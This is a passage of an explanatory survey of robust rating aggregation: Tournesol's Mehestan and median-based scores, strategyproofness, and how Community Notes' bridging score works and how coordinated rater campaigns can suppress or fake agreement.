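### Adding ratings to comparisons

Comparing videos is slow because a rater has to keep two in mind. In *The Benefits of Diversity*, Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues (2026) therefore propose SCoRa, a model that learns from both comparisons and ordinary ratings. It treats a rating as a comparison with an imaginary item, whose score it estimates from the data. They prove that each rating or comparison has limited influence, and that a more favourable rating never lowers an item's score relative to the imaginary one.

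They tested the model on 100 simulated items in five known categories, assuming that a comparison takes eight times as much effort as a rating. The simulated raters rated items first, then mostly compared the ones that seemed best. They measured accuracy by correlation with the true scores, giving much more weight to the best items. With enough effort for 100,000 ratings or 12,500 comparisons, either kind alone gave a correlation of about 0.6. Splitting the effort between the two raised it above 0.9, and spending anywhere from 10% to 90% of the effort on comparisons worked about equally well.

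Mixing ratings and comparisons probably helps because ratings identify the promising items with little effort and comparisons then put them in order. In a simpler test, where every item mattered equally and the pairs were random, comparisons alone did slightly better than the mix.

A recommender's best items matter most, so the first test is more relevant to Tournesol. But 12,500 comparisons of 100 items is 250 per item, whereas Tournesol had about 11 per video in 2024. The gains were also largest when effort was plentiful. Adding a quick rating button might still help Tournesol, mainly because people would use it more often, but its developers can't tell from the simulation how much accuracy to expect.

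### Raters who see only good items

Scores from different raters may not be comparable. Suppose one person compares only excellent lectures and another compares only poor clips. The model centres each person's scores near zero, so the weakest lecture might get −1 and the best clip 1. Combining these scores directly would rank the clip above the lecture, even if both people would prefer the lecture.

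Platforms often rescale each person's scores to run from 0 to 1, but this doesn't solve the problem, because the best clip would get 1 and the weakest lecture 0. Allouah and colleagues prove that, under reasonable conditions, no method that rescales each rater's scores independently can reliably recover preferences that everyone shares. The rescaling has to use items that several people have scored.

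Their solution is an algorithm called Mehestan, after an early parliament in Asia. It has four steps.

1. Rescale each rater's scores to run from 0 to 1.
2. Find a multiplier for each rater by comparing the gaps between their scores with the gaps between other people's scores for the same items.
3. Find an amount to add to each rater's scores in a similar way, by comparing the scores themselves.
4. Combine the adjusted scores for each item with the regularised median.

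In the second step, every other rater $m$ effectively votes on the multiplier of rater $n$. The vote is the average, over all pairs of items $a$ and $b$ that both people scored and scored differently, of

$$\frac{|\tilde\theta_{ma} - \tilde\theta_{mb}|}{|\tilde\theta_{na} - \tilde\theta_{nb}|},$$

where $\tilde\theta$ is a score after the first step. If $m$ puts two items 0.6 apart and $n$ puts them 0.3 apart, the ratio is 2, which is a vote to double $n$'s scores.

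Because an ordinary average of these votes would be easy to manipulate, Mehestan moves outlying votes to the edge of a band around the votes' regularised median before averaging. The band widens as more people vote, so it eventually includes every honest vote and the result is the ordinary average. If all the votes lie between −1 and 1 and the limit on influence is 0.1, this happens once 80 people have voted.

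In an example from Allouah and colleagues, everyone agrees that four items deserve scores of −2, −1, 1 and 2. Half the raters score only the first three items and half score only the last three, using different scales.

| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True score | −2 | −1 | 1 | 2 |
| Group 1, as reported | −3 | −2 | 0 | – |
| Group 2, as reported | – | 0 | 4 | 6 |
| Group 1, rescaled from 0 to 1 | 0 | 0.33 | 1 | – |
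| Group 2, rescaled from 0 to 1 | – | 0 | 0.67 | 1 |
| Group 1, after Mehestan | −0.17 | 0.17 | 0.83 | – |
| Group 2, after Mehestan | – | 0.17 | 0.83 | 1.17 |

After the first step, the groups still disagree about items 2 and 3. Both groups score these items 0.67 apart, so neither needs a multiplier, but group 1's scores are 0.33 higher. With enough raters, Mehestan lowers group 1's scores by 0.17 and raises group 2's by the same amount. The groups then agree, and the gaps between items are in the right proportions.

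### Mehestan's guarantees and tests

Allouah and colleagues prove two main guarantees, one of which is bounded influence. A rater can affect an item's score both directly and by changing other people's scales, so Mehestan limits each operation to $L/7$ to keep the total effect within $L$.

The other is sparse unanimity, which means that the algorithm recovers preferences that everyone shares, even though each person scores only some of the items and uses their own scale. This requires any two raters to have at least two items in common that both scored differently. Each item also needs more than

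$$N_0 = \frac{8}{L}\left(\frac{\text{largest gap between true scores}}{\text{smallest non-zero gap}}\right)^2$$

raters. In the example with four items, the largest gap is 4 and the smallest is 1, so with $L$ at 0.1 each item needs more than 80 × 16 = 1,280 raters. Few Tournesol videos come anywhere near this. The number is sufficient but may not be necessary, so Mehestan can work with far fewer raters, but then without the guarantee.

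Real raters differ in their preferences as well as in how they use the scale, so recovering unanimous preferences is only a minimum test of a voting method. Allouah and colleagues conjecture that no method that bounds each rater's influence can always recover preferences shared by only a majority.

Experiments tested Mehestan on 150 simulated raters and 300 items, with each experiment repeated 20 times. The honest raters agreed about the items but used random scales. To imitate raters who see only part of the range, half the raters had their scores for the top 20% of items removed, and the other half had their scores for the bottom 20% removed. Without attackers, Mehestan recovered the true scores well once people had rated enough items. A plain median did not, even if each rater's scores were first rescaled to run from 0 to 1. But when ratings were very scarce, rescaling and taking the median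 worked better than Mehestan, probably because too few raters had rated the same items.

In the test with attackers, honest raters each scored about 24 of the 300 items (8%), while attackers each scored all 300 and all gave the same random scores. Attackers therefore supplied most of the scores once they made up more than about 7% of the raters. Mehestan withstood them better with $L$ at 0.1 than with no limit on influence, and the limit reduced accuracy only slightly when everyone was honest. But random scores are a crude attack, and someone who wanted to promote one video would copy honest raters' scores on everything else.

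Hoang and colleagues tested the whole Tournesol system against more hostile raters, who reversed the honest raters' typical preferences, in a simulation with 30 raters and 50 items. With a small $L$, the final scores were still positively correlated with the truth when most raters were hostile. When most raters were honest, a larger $L$ gave more accurate scores. Trust scores partly explain the first result, since the simulation assumed that no hostile rater had a trusted email address.

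### Tournesol's 100 calibration raters

Tournesol uses a modified version of Mehestan. The original compares every pair of raters on every pair of items they share, which is too slow for frequent updates on Tournesol's small server. Many Tournesol raters have also judged too few videos to be compared reliably with anyone else.

Tournesol therefore chooses up to 100 calibration raters, the people who have compared the most videos among those with a trust score of at least 0.1. It adjusts their scales to one another and then fits everyone else's to theirs. Hoang and colleagues acknowledge that this favours accuracy over security, but they considered it acceptable because Tournesol had few active raters and scaling errors didn't seem too critical.

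A single vouch can be enough to meet the entry requirement. A newcomer then needs only to compare enough videos, which a program could do. An attacker with several such accounts could distort the scales of many honest raters, and the final median doesn't remove this error. If the calibration raters shifted everyone's scores for a video by 0.5, its final score could also shift by 0.5, five times the most a single rater can shift it directly.

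Attackers would find it hard to use a change of scale against one video, because it affects everything a person has rated. They could more easily harm a whole category, such as videos by one political side, if the category's fans rated little else. Raising the minimum trust score to 0.5 would require newcomers to have several supporters, but it would also exclude some active and honest raters.

Scaling can produce extreme scores even without an attack. Hoang and colleagues found that many scaled scores on Tournesol were more than 30 standard deviations from the mean. Tournesol therefore sets the final scale using a measure of spread designed to fit 90% of the scores, so that a few extreme scores don't compress the rest into a narrow range.

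### When honesty is the best strategy

Bounding each rater's influence limits what a dishonest rater can achieve, but it doesn't give raters a reason to be honest. A voting method is strategyproof if nobody can bring the result closer to what they want by misreporting their opinion.

Raters can move a mean further by exaggerating. If the average is 4, a rater who honestly thinks the score should be 3 can lower it more by reporting 1. If the median is 4, reporting 1 has the same effect as reporting 3, because the median depends only on how many ratings are on each side of it. The economist Hervé Moulin proved in 1980 that the median of a single quantity is strategyproof, meaning that raters cannot get a result they prefer by misreporting, even if they coordinate as a group.

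A small exception arises when the number of raters is even and the platform takes the midpoint of the two middle scores. If one of two raters wants a score of 0 and the other reports 1, reporting honestly gives 0.5, but the first rater can get 0 by reporting −1. Moulin fixed this by adding an imaginary voter, so that there is always a single middle score.

The regularised median also gives raters no reason to exaggerate when they score a single item directly, because a rater who thinks the score is too low already pulls it upwards with full force. Tournesol's version is a little less robust because it weakens the pull of uncertain scores. If the gap between a rater's score and the current result equals that score's margin of uncertainty, the rater pulls with 71% of full force. Tripling this gap by exaggerating would raise the pull to 95%, if the uncertainty stayed the same. Raters can also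 affect their own scale by exaggerating. Allouah and colleagues leave open how far Mehestan as a whole is strategyproof.

Scoring several criteria at once creates a stronger incentive to exaggerate. The geometric median treats each person's scores as a point in space, with one dimension per criterion, and finds the point with the smallest total distance to them. As with the ordinary median, each rater pulls on the result with the same force, however far away their scores are, so a minority of colluding raters can't move it arbitrarily far. But raters can now choose the direction of their pull, and they may get a result they prefer by reporting scores that pull in a different direction from their honest ones.

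Suppose raters judge videos on reliability and entertainment, and they disagree so widely about reliability that the same force moves the reliability score four times as far as the entertainment score. A rater who thinks both scores are much too low, by equal amounts, would honestly pull on each with a force of 0.71. By exaggerating their disagreement with the reliability score, they could pull with a force of 0.97 on reliability and 0.24 on entertainment, which would move the result about 17% further towards what they want.

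*On the Strategyproofness of the Geometric Median* (El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2023) proves that no general limit exists on how much a rater can gain by lying. In a simple case with three raters, honesty leaves the result about 15% further from the rater's preferred point than lying does, and in other cases the difference can be arbitrarily large. However, large gains require a very particular set of opinions. With many other raters whose opinions are drawn independently from the same distribution, the gain is very likely to stay below a limit that depends on that distribution.

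More worryingly, strategic raters exaggerate along the lines on which people are already most divided. This makes reported opinions look more polarised, which gives the next rater more reason to exaggerate too. Eventually, raters might effectively ignore every criterion except the most divisive one. El-Mhamdi and colleagues suggest reducing the incentive by rescaling the space to weaken pulls along polarised dimensions. Tournesol avoids the problem by scoring each criterion separately, so a rater's pull on reliability doesn't use up their pull on entertainment.

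### When most raters are dishonest

A median cannot protect an item's score if attackers hold most of the voting rights on that item. Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar (2016) prove in *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents* that a system's owner can still find good items when honest raters are a minority, if the owner personally rates a small number of items.

In their simplest setting, there are as many raters as items, and at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the raters are reliable. The rest may collude and may know exactly how the reliable raters behave. The owner wants to find the best fraction $\beta$ of the items and assigns each rater a random selection. With 99% probability, the method finds a set whose average quality, on a scale from 0 to 1, is at most $\varepsilon$ below that of the true best set. Apart from constant factors, this requires

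$$\frac{1}{\beta\alpha^3\varepsilon^4} \text{ ratings from each rater and } \frac{\log(1/\alpha\beta\varepsilon)}{\beta\varepsilon^2} \text{ from the owner.}$$

Neither number depends on how many raters or items there are, so in principle the owner's work stays the same as the platform grows.

The owner has to rate some items because the owner can't always tell from the raters' ratings alone who is honest. If a quarter of the raters are honest, the attackers could form three other groups of the same size, each agreeing on its own shuffled version of the honest ranking. All four groups would be equally consistent, but a few ratings by the owner would be enough to identify the honest group.

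The method looks for large groups of raters who seem to agree. Two raters rarely rate any of the same items, so it can't compare them directly. Instead, it estimates which items each rater would put in the top fraction $\beta$, choosing estimates that fit the ratings while keeping the number of different patterns low. It then picks the raters whose estimated favourites scored highest in the owner's ratings, and combines their choices.

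Each rater gets the same number of estimated favourites. Without this rule, a spammer could gain influence by giving top marks to half the items when honest raters gave them to only a tenth. The owner should also rate items last, so that attackers can't adapt to the owner's answers.

The method needs far more ratings than the theorem first suggests. If 40% of raters are reliable, the target is the top 10%, and the allowed loss is 0.1, the formulas give about 1.6 million ratings from each rater and 5,500 from the owner, before constant factors. Steinhardt and colleagues acknowledge that the number for raters is probably higher than necessary. Halving the allowed loss would multiply the number for each rater by 16.

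The guarantee also applies only to the average quality of the chosen set. If the owner selects 1,000 items and allows a loss of 0.1, the set could include 100 worthless items in place of perfect ones. A campaign to promote one video could therefore succeed without violating the guarantee. Tournesol, by contrast, limits influence on each video separately.

The theorem requires random assignment and reliable raters who make independent errors and broadly agree with the owner about which items are better. Tournesol's raters choose their own videos, and using one person's ratings to decide which group is honest would defeat much of the purpose of asking a crowd. The method suits an auditor better, because an auditor can assign the items and has to define quality anyway.

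## Scores that require agreement between people who usually disagree

The medians used in Tournesol's scores limit how much each rater can change them, but a large enough group of real people can still outweigh everyone else. Community Notes tries to prevent this with a bridging score, which is high only when people who usually disagree with each other rate the same note highly. Extra supporters from one side raise the score very little.

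### How Community Notes scores a note

Contributors rate each note "helpful", "somewhat helpful" or "not helpful", and X records these answers as 1, 0.5 and 0. Originally, the public saw a note only if at least 84% of its ratings were "helpful". According to *Birdwatch* (Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues, 2022), a paper by the Twitter team that designed the replacement, outside researchers had found that coordinated groups could abuse this rule. At the end of February 2022 Twitter switched to a model that predicts each rating as

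$$\hat r_{un} = \mu + l_u + q_n + f_u\,g_n.$$

Here $\mu$ is an overall average, $l_u$ is the leniency of rater $u$, $q_n$ is the quality of note $n$, $f_u$ is the rater's position and $g_n$ is the note's position. Both positions lie on a single line that mostly matches the political left-right spectrum. The last term raises the predicted rating if the rater and the note are on the same side of zero and lowers it if they are on opposite sides.

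X doesn't ask contributors about their politics. It fits all the numbers to the ratings at once, so people who judge the same notes alike end up with similar positions. Writing $r_{un}$ for the actual rating, X chooses the values that minimise

$$\sum (r_{un}-\hat r_{un})^2 + 0.15\left(\mu^2 + \sum l_u^2 + \sum q_n^2\right) + 0.03\left(\sum f_u^2 + \sum g_n^2\right).$$

The penalty on quality is five times the penalty on position, so when either could explain a note's good ratings, the model tends to attribute them mostly to position.

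Many recommendation algorithms use matrix factorisation to find items that suit a person's tastes. Community Notes uses it to remove the effect of viewpoint, and scores each note only on the quality term. X shows a note if this term is at least about 0.40 and the note's position on the viewpoint scale is between −0.5 and 0.5. The note also needs at least five ratings, from people who have each made at least ten, and must pass several other checks. X's public summary of the rule is that enough contributors "from different points of view" must find the note helpful.

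### A worked example

Suppose nine raters at position −1 call a note helpful (1) and one rater at +1 calls it not helpful (0). The average rating is 0.9. Leaving out leniency, the penalties and the overall average, the model fits these ratings exactly if the note's quality $q$ and position $g$ satisfy $q - g = 1$ and $q + g = 0$, which gives $q = 0.5$ and $g = -0.5$. With 99 supporters instead of nine, the average would rise to 0.99, but the quality would still be 0.5.

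Four fifths of the raters on each side rate a second note "helpful", and the rest rate it "not helpful". Each side's average is 0.8, so the note's quality is 0.8 and its position is 0. It ranks higher than the first note, although the old 84% rule would have published the first and withheld the second. A plain 20% quantile, which Tournesol uses as the basis for its scores, would also favour the first note.

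These scores include the overall average, $\mu$, which must be subtracted before they can be compared with the 0.40 threshold. Truong and colleagues' *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* gives a fitted value of about 0.17 for $\mu$ on X's full data. The first note's score then becomes 0.33, which fails, and the second's becomes 0.63, which passes.

The calculation resembles Pennycook and Rand's method of giving the two parties equal weight, except that X infers the sides from the ratings. The calculation can also produce a score when only one side has rated a note. The table shows the results, including penalties, if nine raters of average leniency all call a note helpful, nobody else rates it, and the raters' positions stay fixed.

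| Position of all nine raters | Note's quality | Note's position | Passes both tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.82 | 0 | Yes |
| −0.25 | 0.62 | −0.78 | No |
| −0.5 | 0.37 | −0.92 | No |
| −1 | 0.14 | −0.69 | No |

*Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) explains that the position term absorbs the support of a narrow coalition, however large or unanimous. The second row shows why X also limits the note's position. Mildly partisan supporters can push the note's quality above 0.40 by themselves, but its position then reveals their partisan lean.

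Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026), in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, point out that the model's penalties keep a newcomer's position near zero until enough ratings accumulate. This is a sensible default, because a handful of ratings says little about someone's views. But it means the model treats newcomers as neutral, and approval from neutral raters raises a note's quality score the most. Nine raters at zero can therefore raise a note's score without support from anyone else.

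### What the score measures

A bridging score measures approval across groups. It reflects accuracy only as far as people on both sides recognise accurate notes and rate them highly. Raters on both sides can approve a false note because they believe the same myth, and dislike from either side can keep an accurate note from passing.

Wojcik and colleagues therefore tested understanding and approval separately, in survey experiments with representative samples of Twitter users. They measured understanding by whether seeing a note made people less likely to agree with a misleading tweet's claims. They found that the notes their model selected did better overall than the average note or those chosen by the 84% rule. On Twitter, people who saw the selected notes were less likely to reshare the posts. The whole team worked for Twitter, but other researchers have since found that notes reduce resharing.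 *Auditing the Auditors* cites research in which posts received about 50% fewer reposts when a note appeared within 12 hours, and less than 10% fewer when it took about 48 hours.

Notes can also be very accurate, even on a divisive subject. *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* cites a study in which medical professionals judged 97% of 205 notes about COVID-19 to be accurate. This figure doesn't measure how many misleading posts went without a note.

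The strongest reason to require agreement is that it stops either side from publishing its own corrections just by outnumbering the other. Readers may also take a correction more seriously if people on their own side support it. In a 2019 survey, about half of Americans thought fact-checkers were biased, and Republicans were much more likely than Democrats to think so.

*Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026) compares Community Notes before and after the 2022 switch to requiring agreement between raters who usually disagree. Ten independent evaluators judged 80 notes from each period. The later notes scored higher on average (28.8 compared with 15.5), but the difference was not significant (p = 0.155), so this is weak evidence that the notes improved. There is clearer evidence that requiring agreement reduced coverage,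 because the new rule reached a verdict on fewer notes.

### Accurate corrections that divide people

In June 2026 a false claim spread on X that Spencer Pratt, a candidate for mayor of Los Angeles, had received none of the 24,000 votes in a late update to the count. DiResta (2026) reports in *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election* that users wrote about fifty notes to correct it, but none appeared because raters couldn't agree on verifiable facts. More ratings would not necessarily have helped, because when one side keeps rejecting a note, further support from the other side mostly moves the note's estimated position toward that side and does little to raise its quality score.

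X publishes a smaller share of the notes written on divisive topics. In the June 2026 data that *Two Fault Lines* analysed, it had published 27.2% of notes about scams and fraud, but 7.4% of those about elections, 6.7% about immigration and 6.3% about Israel and Gaza. Some of this gap could be deserved, since people may write worse notes when they are angry. But *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion from 1.9 million notes, using separate measures of ideology in 13 countries.

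The harm is greater if readers treat the absence of a note as a sign that a post is accurate. *Two Fault Lines* cites experiments with other kinds of warnings, in which people found unmarked false headlines more believable when some other false headlines carried a warning. A system that reliably corrects fake giveaways but rarely corrects election rumours could therefore make the rumours more convincing.

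Delay has a similar effect. Bertani and colleagues cite an average wait of 26 hours before a note appears, while a post gets half its reposts in about six hours. Requiring broad agreement probably lengthens the wait, because raters from both sides have to rate the note first.

Lowering the threshold would release some accurate notes, but also partisan ones that the rule is meant to stop. A platform could instead keep bridging for most posts and send disputed factual claims to professional fact-checkers. Meta, by contrast, announced in January 2025 that it would replace its American fact-checking programme with a system based on X's algorithm (de la Fuente, Doctor and Hohlfeld, 2025, *The trust-consensus paradox*). The objection is strongest against this kind of replacement, because it leaves nothing else to correct the posts on which users can't agree.

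### Disagreements that do not run from left to right

A model that places raters along a single line can represent only one kind of disagreement. Two conservatives may agree about taxes but differ over whether to trust public health agencies. If both find a note helpful, they have agreed despite a real difference that the model can't represent.

*Two Fault Lines* tested this by fitting the model to X's data with more than one position for each rater and note, then predicting ratings left out of the fit. Adding a second position cut the typical prediction error by 6%, from 0.309 to 0.290, while a third cut it by only another 0.3%. The study interprets the second line as trust in institutions. This is plausible given the topics at its extremes, COVID-19 and Ukraine, but nobody measured raters' trust directly.

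The second line also helps explain which notes X publishes. Among notes with at least 100 ratings that barely divided left from right, X published 71.5% of those that divided people least on the second line and 11.7% of those that divided them most. Adding a second position to the model would not alone get the unpublished notes published, because their quality scores would stay low. X would have to decide whether a note needs approval across both divides, which is stricter than the current rule, or across either one, which is looser. X has so far used only one line, partly because most people rate too few notes for the model to estimate two positions reliably.

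Some notes go unpublished because too few people rate them. X published 7.8% of the notes written in Greek script, compared with 10.9% of all notes. When the study adjusted for the smaller number of ratings that Greek notes receive, their publication rate rose to 11.7%, so the shortage of ratings could account for the whole gap.

### Pressure to agree

A rule that rewards agreement may also change how people rate. Bertani and colleagues found that contributors were less clearly split into two opposing camps after the 2022 switch. Their measure of this division fell from 0.74 to 0.65, and the same pattern appeared among people who were active both before and after. But the share of negative interactions rose from 32% to 39%.

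*Auditing the Auditors* describes a similar change less favourably. In September 2022, Community Notes began awarding points to people whose ratings matched a note's eventual verdict, and new contributors needed points before they could write notes. Over the following months, raters on the smaller side moved towards the centre, with their average distance from zero falling from 0.52 to 0.41. Among 1,202 people active before and after the change, the correlation between their ratings and the last term of the model fell from 0.79 to 0.53. The paper interprets this as people in the minority conforming to the verdict they expected from the majority.

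Neither study had a comparison group exempt from the new rule, and the programme was growing and changing in other ways during both study periods. Their explanations are also hard to separate using ratings alone, because someone who has become fairer and someone who has learned which answer earns points can give identical ratings.

*Auditing the Auditors* proposes giving more weight to people whose ratings are predictable once the model has allowed for their leniency and position. A consistent dissenter would then keep their influence. Goyal and colleagues object to this because a rater who always votes with their political side is predictable but adds no information about quality. They instead estimate how closely each person's ratings follow the notes' quality after removing the effect of politics. On notes with many ratings, their method needed 26% to 40% fewer ratings to match the standard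 model's accuracy. But because it estimates quality from the same crowd's ratings, it still favours people who agree with the crowd about quality.

### Bridging scores for whole feeds

The same formula could rank posts or videos. A platform would ask people to judge the items themselves, fit the model to those judgments and sort the items by estimated quality instead of applying a threshold. Researchers have proposed using bridging scores this way in recommendation algorithms generally, on the theory that creators would gain from making content that appeals to several groups.

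A feed ranked only by such a score could easily end up with little political content. In *Two Fault Lines*, the words most typical of published notes near the centre included "scam", "giveaway" and "airdrop", because almost everyone dislikes fraud. Posts about recipes and rescued dogs would probably have the same advantage. One remedy is to compare political posts only with each other.

Stray and colleagues tested five alternative rankings on Facebook, Reddit and X. One of them, Diverse Approval, took a similar approach. It replaced posts about political and social issues with others on these topics that a language model predicted both average Republicans and average Democrats would find valuable, interesting and engaging. Hostility between the parties fell slightly among its 1,433 users, but the change was not significant. Diverse Approval was the only alternative that appeared to reduce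 time spent on X.

Two other rankings used "bridging" more loosely, to mean posts with qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning. One only promoted these posts and had no significant effect on hostility. The other also demoted insults and moral outrage, and it reduced hostility by a statistically significant 0.042 standard deviations, but Stray and colleagues could not establish that it worked better than the first. Inserting credible news reduced hostility by a similar amount, 0.044 standard deviations. The trial therefore gives little reason to prefer predicted cross-party approval to simpler changes.

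### A test with simulated raters

Nobody knows which notes on X are truly helpful, so researchers can't directly count how often the algorithm misclassifies them. Truong and colleagues therefore simulated notes and raters. They gave each note a true quality and position and each rater a true leniency and position, and generated ratings from these values. They then ran X's open-source algorithm on the ratings and compared the notes it published with those that deserved publication according to their true values.

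Most of Truong and colleagues' simulations had 20,000 notes and 10,750 raters, who made about 1.84 million ratings. The number of ratings per note and per rater followed X's real distribution, as did the overall mix of answers (59.6% helpful, 37.4% not helpful and 3.0% in between). They focused on two error rates. The suppression rate is the share of truly helpful notes that the algorithm fails to publish. The pollution rate is the share of published notes that are truly unhelpful, including notes too slanted to pass the test on position.

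The algorithm worked very well in a small preliminary test where 2,000 people each rated all 2,000 notes. It left 1.3% of helpful notes unpublished, and 7.0% of the notes it published were unhelpful. With a realistic number of ratings, it left more than 40% of helpful notes unpublished, even though every rater was honest. The paper also gives a range of 30% to 40% for its most favourable case. The share of helpful notes left unpublished rose above 80% when raters differed greatly in leniency. When the notes were highly polarised, almost 80% of those published were unhelpful.

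Many of these errors must have been small. In the most favourable case, the published notes were on average only about 1% less helpful than the notes that should have appeared. The damage to readers came mainly from missing notes.

Truong and colleagues then added two kinds of dishonest rater. The first kind, acting independently, tried to suppress every note good enough to publish and rated all other notes honestly. When about 12% of raters behaved like this, the system published only unhelpful notes.

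The second kind of attacker targeted only helpful notes from one political side. Suppression of that side's notes began to rise when these attackers made up about 5% of all raters, and reached 100% at about 20%. The share of the targeted side's notes that the algorithm published fell from around 20% to 1%, while the other side's notes were almost unaffected. Fewer attackers were needed when honest raters were polarised or chose notes mainly from one side. Depending on these conditions, it took between 5% and 19% of raters to suppress 90% of the targeted notes.

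X could detect such a campaign from a sudden fall in one side's published notes, but only if it knew which side each note was on. The algorithm's estimates of position became much less accurate as the number of attackers grew, so Truong and colleagues recommend classifying notes by some independent means.

### Why the filter for bad raters fails

X scores notes in two rounds. After the first, it compares each person's ratings with that round's verdicts on the notes. According to Community Notes' *Contributor scores*, the second round counts only ratings from people with a helpfulness score of at least 0.66, which roughly means that two thirds of their ratings must match the verdicts. The weakness of this filter is that bad raters helped to decide the verdicts they are checked against.

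Suppose 30 notes have received a verdict, and 12 of them are truly helpful. A dishonest rater calls those 12 unhelpful and judges the other 18 correctly. If every first-round verdict is correct, the dishonest rater matches 18 out of 30, or 60%, and X removes them. If attackers reverse the verdicts on three of the helpful notes, the dishonest rater matches 21 out of 30, or 70%, and stays. If attackers reverse all 12, the dishonest rater matches every verdict, while an honest rater matches only 60% and loses their influence.

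The simulations show the same tipping point. The filter removed nearly all the indiscriminate attackers when there were few of them, but stopped working once they reached about 12% of raters. Against coordinated attackers, most of the people it removed were honest, even when it also caught many attackers. Switching the filter off made little difference to the results.

A stricter cut-off would not fix this, because once the verdicts had shifted, it would also remove more of the honest raters. X could instead judge raters on a small set of notes that trusted experts had checked, as employers do with questions whose answers they already know. Attackers could not change the experts' verdicts by voting, but X would have to choose the experts, which Community Notes was meant to avoid.

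### What the simulation leaves out

The 40% figure comes from a model, not from measurements on X. Truong and colleagues matched the model to the real mix of ratings, but many combinations of quality, leniency and polarisation produce that mix, and some gave much higher error rates than others. They also had to assume how people turn an opinion into a rating.

Their attackers were unusually capable in some respects. Each could tell whether a note deserved publication, which honest raters often struggle to do. Truong and colleagues also chose them at random from raters who had made about 170 ratings each on average, so many began with a long record that a new fake account would have to build. Wrecking the whole system would take 12% of raters, which is more than 130,000 accounts in X's own data. Pushing one weak note's quality score over the threshold can take far fewer, as Selvam and colleagues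 found in tests on X's data.

In other respects, the simulation made the algorithm's task easier. Like the model, it assumed that all political disagreement lies along one dimension, so any errors caused by a second dimension would add to those that Truong and colleagues found.

The simulation also left out some of X's production safeguards. Selvam and colleagues, four of whom work on Community Notes, list several that lie outside the core model. X looks for cliques of people who rate together, predicts whether a note's status is likely to flip, and holds provisionally helpful notes back while it gathers more ratings. It also runs separate models for particular topics and groups of contributors. The simulated ratings lacked the topic and timing data that these safeguards could use.

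The delay and the prediction of flips seem more useful for stopping a bad note than for rescuing a good one that attackers have voted down. Clique detection is more relevant to attacks that suppress good notes. The simulated attackers rated notes assigned to them largely at random, so they would not have looked much like a clique, but a real group that sends its members to the same few posts might.

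## Coordinated campaigns against agreement scores

During the 2024 UK general election, five accounts on X worked together to get corrective notes removed from posts by the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, and other Conservative accounts. Indicator, which uncovered the group, found an unusually large drop in visible notes across 84 of these posts. The campaign may be the first documented case of systematic political manipulation of Community Notes.

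### What the five accounts did

The best evidence that the five accounts coordinated is the wording of their notes. They regularly wrote "No Note Needed" notes, which argue that a post isn't misleading, on the posts they wanted to protect, sometimes using exactly the same text. They also voted against 97% of the corrective notes on those posts, but five sincere Conservatives might have done that without contacting each other. Two of the accounts were active almost exclusively during the election.

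Indicator could not establish who was behind the accounts, and neither X nor the press offices of the Conservative and Labour parties answered its questions. A high proportion of the notes the group targeted lost their helpful rating, though some kept it. Some of the group's arguments were correct, so a few of the notes may have deserved to lose the rating.

Five accounts are far fewer than the 5% to 20% of all raters that attackers needed in simulations from *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*. But those attackers were trying to suppress one side's notes across the whole system, while the British group had only 84 posts to deal with. A bridging score also gives a small group a lot of influence over a note that few others on the group's side have rated.

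Suppose 28 of 40 left-wing raters and four of five right-wing raters found a note helpful. If the two sides sit at −1 and +1 and the penalties are left out, the note's quality is the average of the two sides' approval rates, 0.75. Subtracting the overall average of 0.17 gives a score of 0.58, above the threshold of 0.40. If five hostile accounts on the right then rate the note unhelpful, that side's approval falls from 80% to 40% and the score falls to 0.38. The note disappears, although the share of all raters who found it helpful has fallen from 71% to 64%. If 40 right-wing raters had judged the note, with the same 80% approval, the five accounts would have lowered its score by only about 0.04.

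Larger and looser groups have tried the same thing. Columbia Journalism Review found Telegram users trying to push displayed notes back into the "Needs More Ratings" category, where the public can't see them.

### How often displayed notes disappear

Notes also disappear without any known campaign. In *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X*, Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs (2026) followed 43,782 notes that X had displayed between December 2022 and June 2024, and 13,202 of them (30.2%) later lost their helpful status. If each of the 84 Conservative posts had carried one displayed note, about 25 of the notes would have disappeared at this rate. Disappearances are therefore weak evidence of manipulation unless their rate is clearly abnormal.

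The odds of disappearing were about 18% higher for notes on political posts and 17% higher for notes on health posts, but 31% lower for notes on science posts. Notes were also more likely to disappear from posts by verified users. They were less likely to disappear from posts by right-leaning authors than from posts by left-leaning authors, which makes the losses on Conservative posts look more unusual.

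Chuai and colleagues then looked at ratings in the four hours before and after a note appeared. The number of ratings jumped by 39.3% as soon as a note appeared. The jump was 89.5% for notes that later disappeared and 17.3% for notes that stayed up. Most of the extra ratings were favourable, even for those that disappeared.

To explain this, Chuai and colleagues grouped raters by how closely their past ratings matched those of the note's author. After the note appeared, raters who usually agreed with the author became more favourable, as did the large group in between, while those who usually disagreed became less favourable. This last group supplied only 7.9% of the ratings, but a bridging score depends heavily on such raters. When Chuai and colleagues reran X's algorithm without the ratings this group gave after notes appeared, the scores of the notes that had disappeared rose the most.

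Chuai and colleagues conclude that notes disappear mainly because of polarised or strategic rating, not because they are bad. The rerun is weaker evidence for this than it looks, since removing a note's critics should raise its score whether or not the critics are right. Better evidence is that opponents turned against notes citing high-quality sources, although a note can misrepresent a good source. Chuai and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate individual bias, partisan disagreement and coordination in their data.

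Chance probably explains some of the losses too. X displays a note when its score crosses the threshold, and some notes cross it because their early raters happened to be unusually generous. The scores of those notes would tend to fall as more typical raters arrived, even if no one changed their behaviour.

### Faking agreement

A campaign can also try to get a bad note published. Extra supporters from one side do little to raise a bridging score, so the campaign needs approval that seems to come from both sides.

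Attackers can fake this approval because X estimates a rater's viewpoint entirely from past ratings, so it can't tell a conservative from someone who has merely rated notes as a conservative would. One group can therefore control accounts that appear to disagree and have them all support the same note, which Selvam and colleagues call synthetic consensus. In their simulation, one attacker's 100 accounts had estimated positions from −0.4 to 0.4, on both sides of the political divide.

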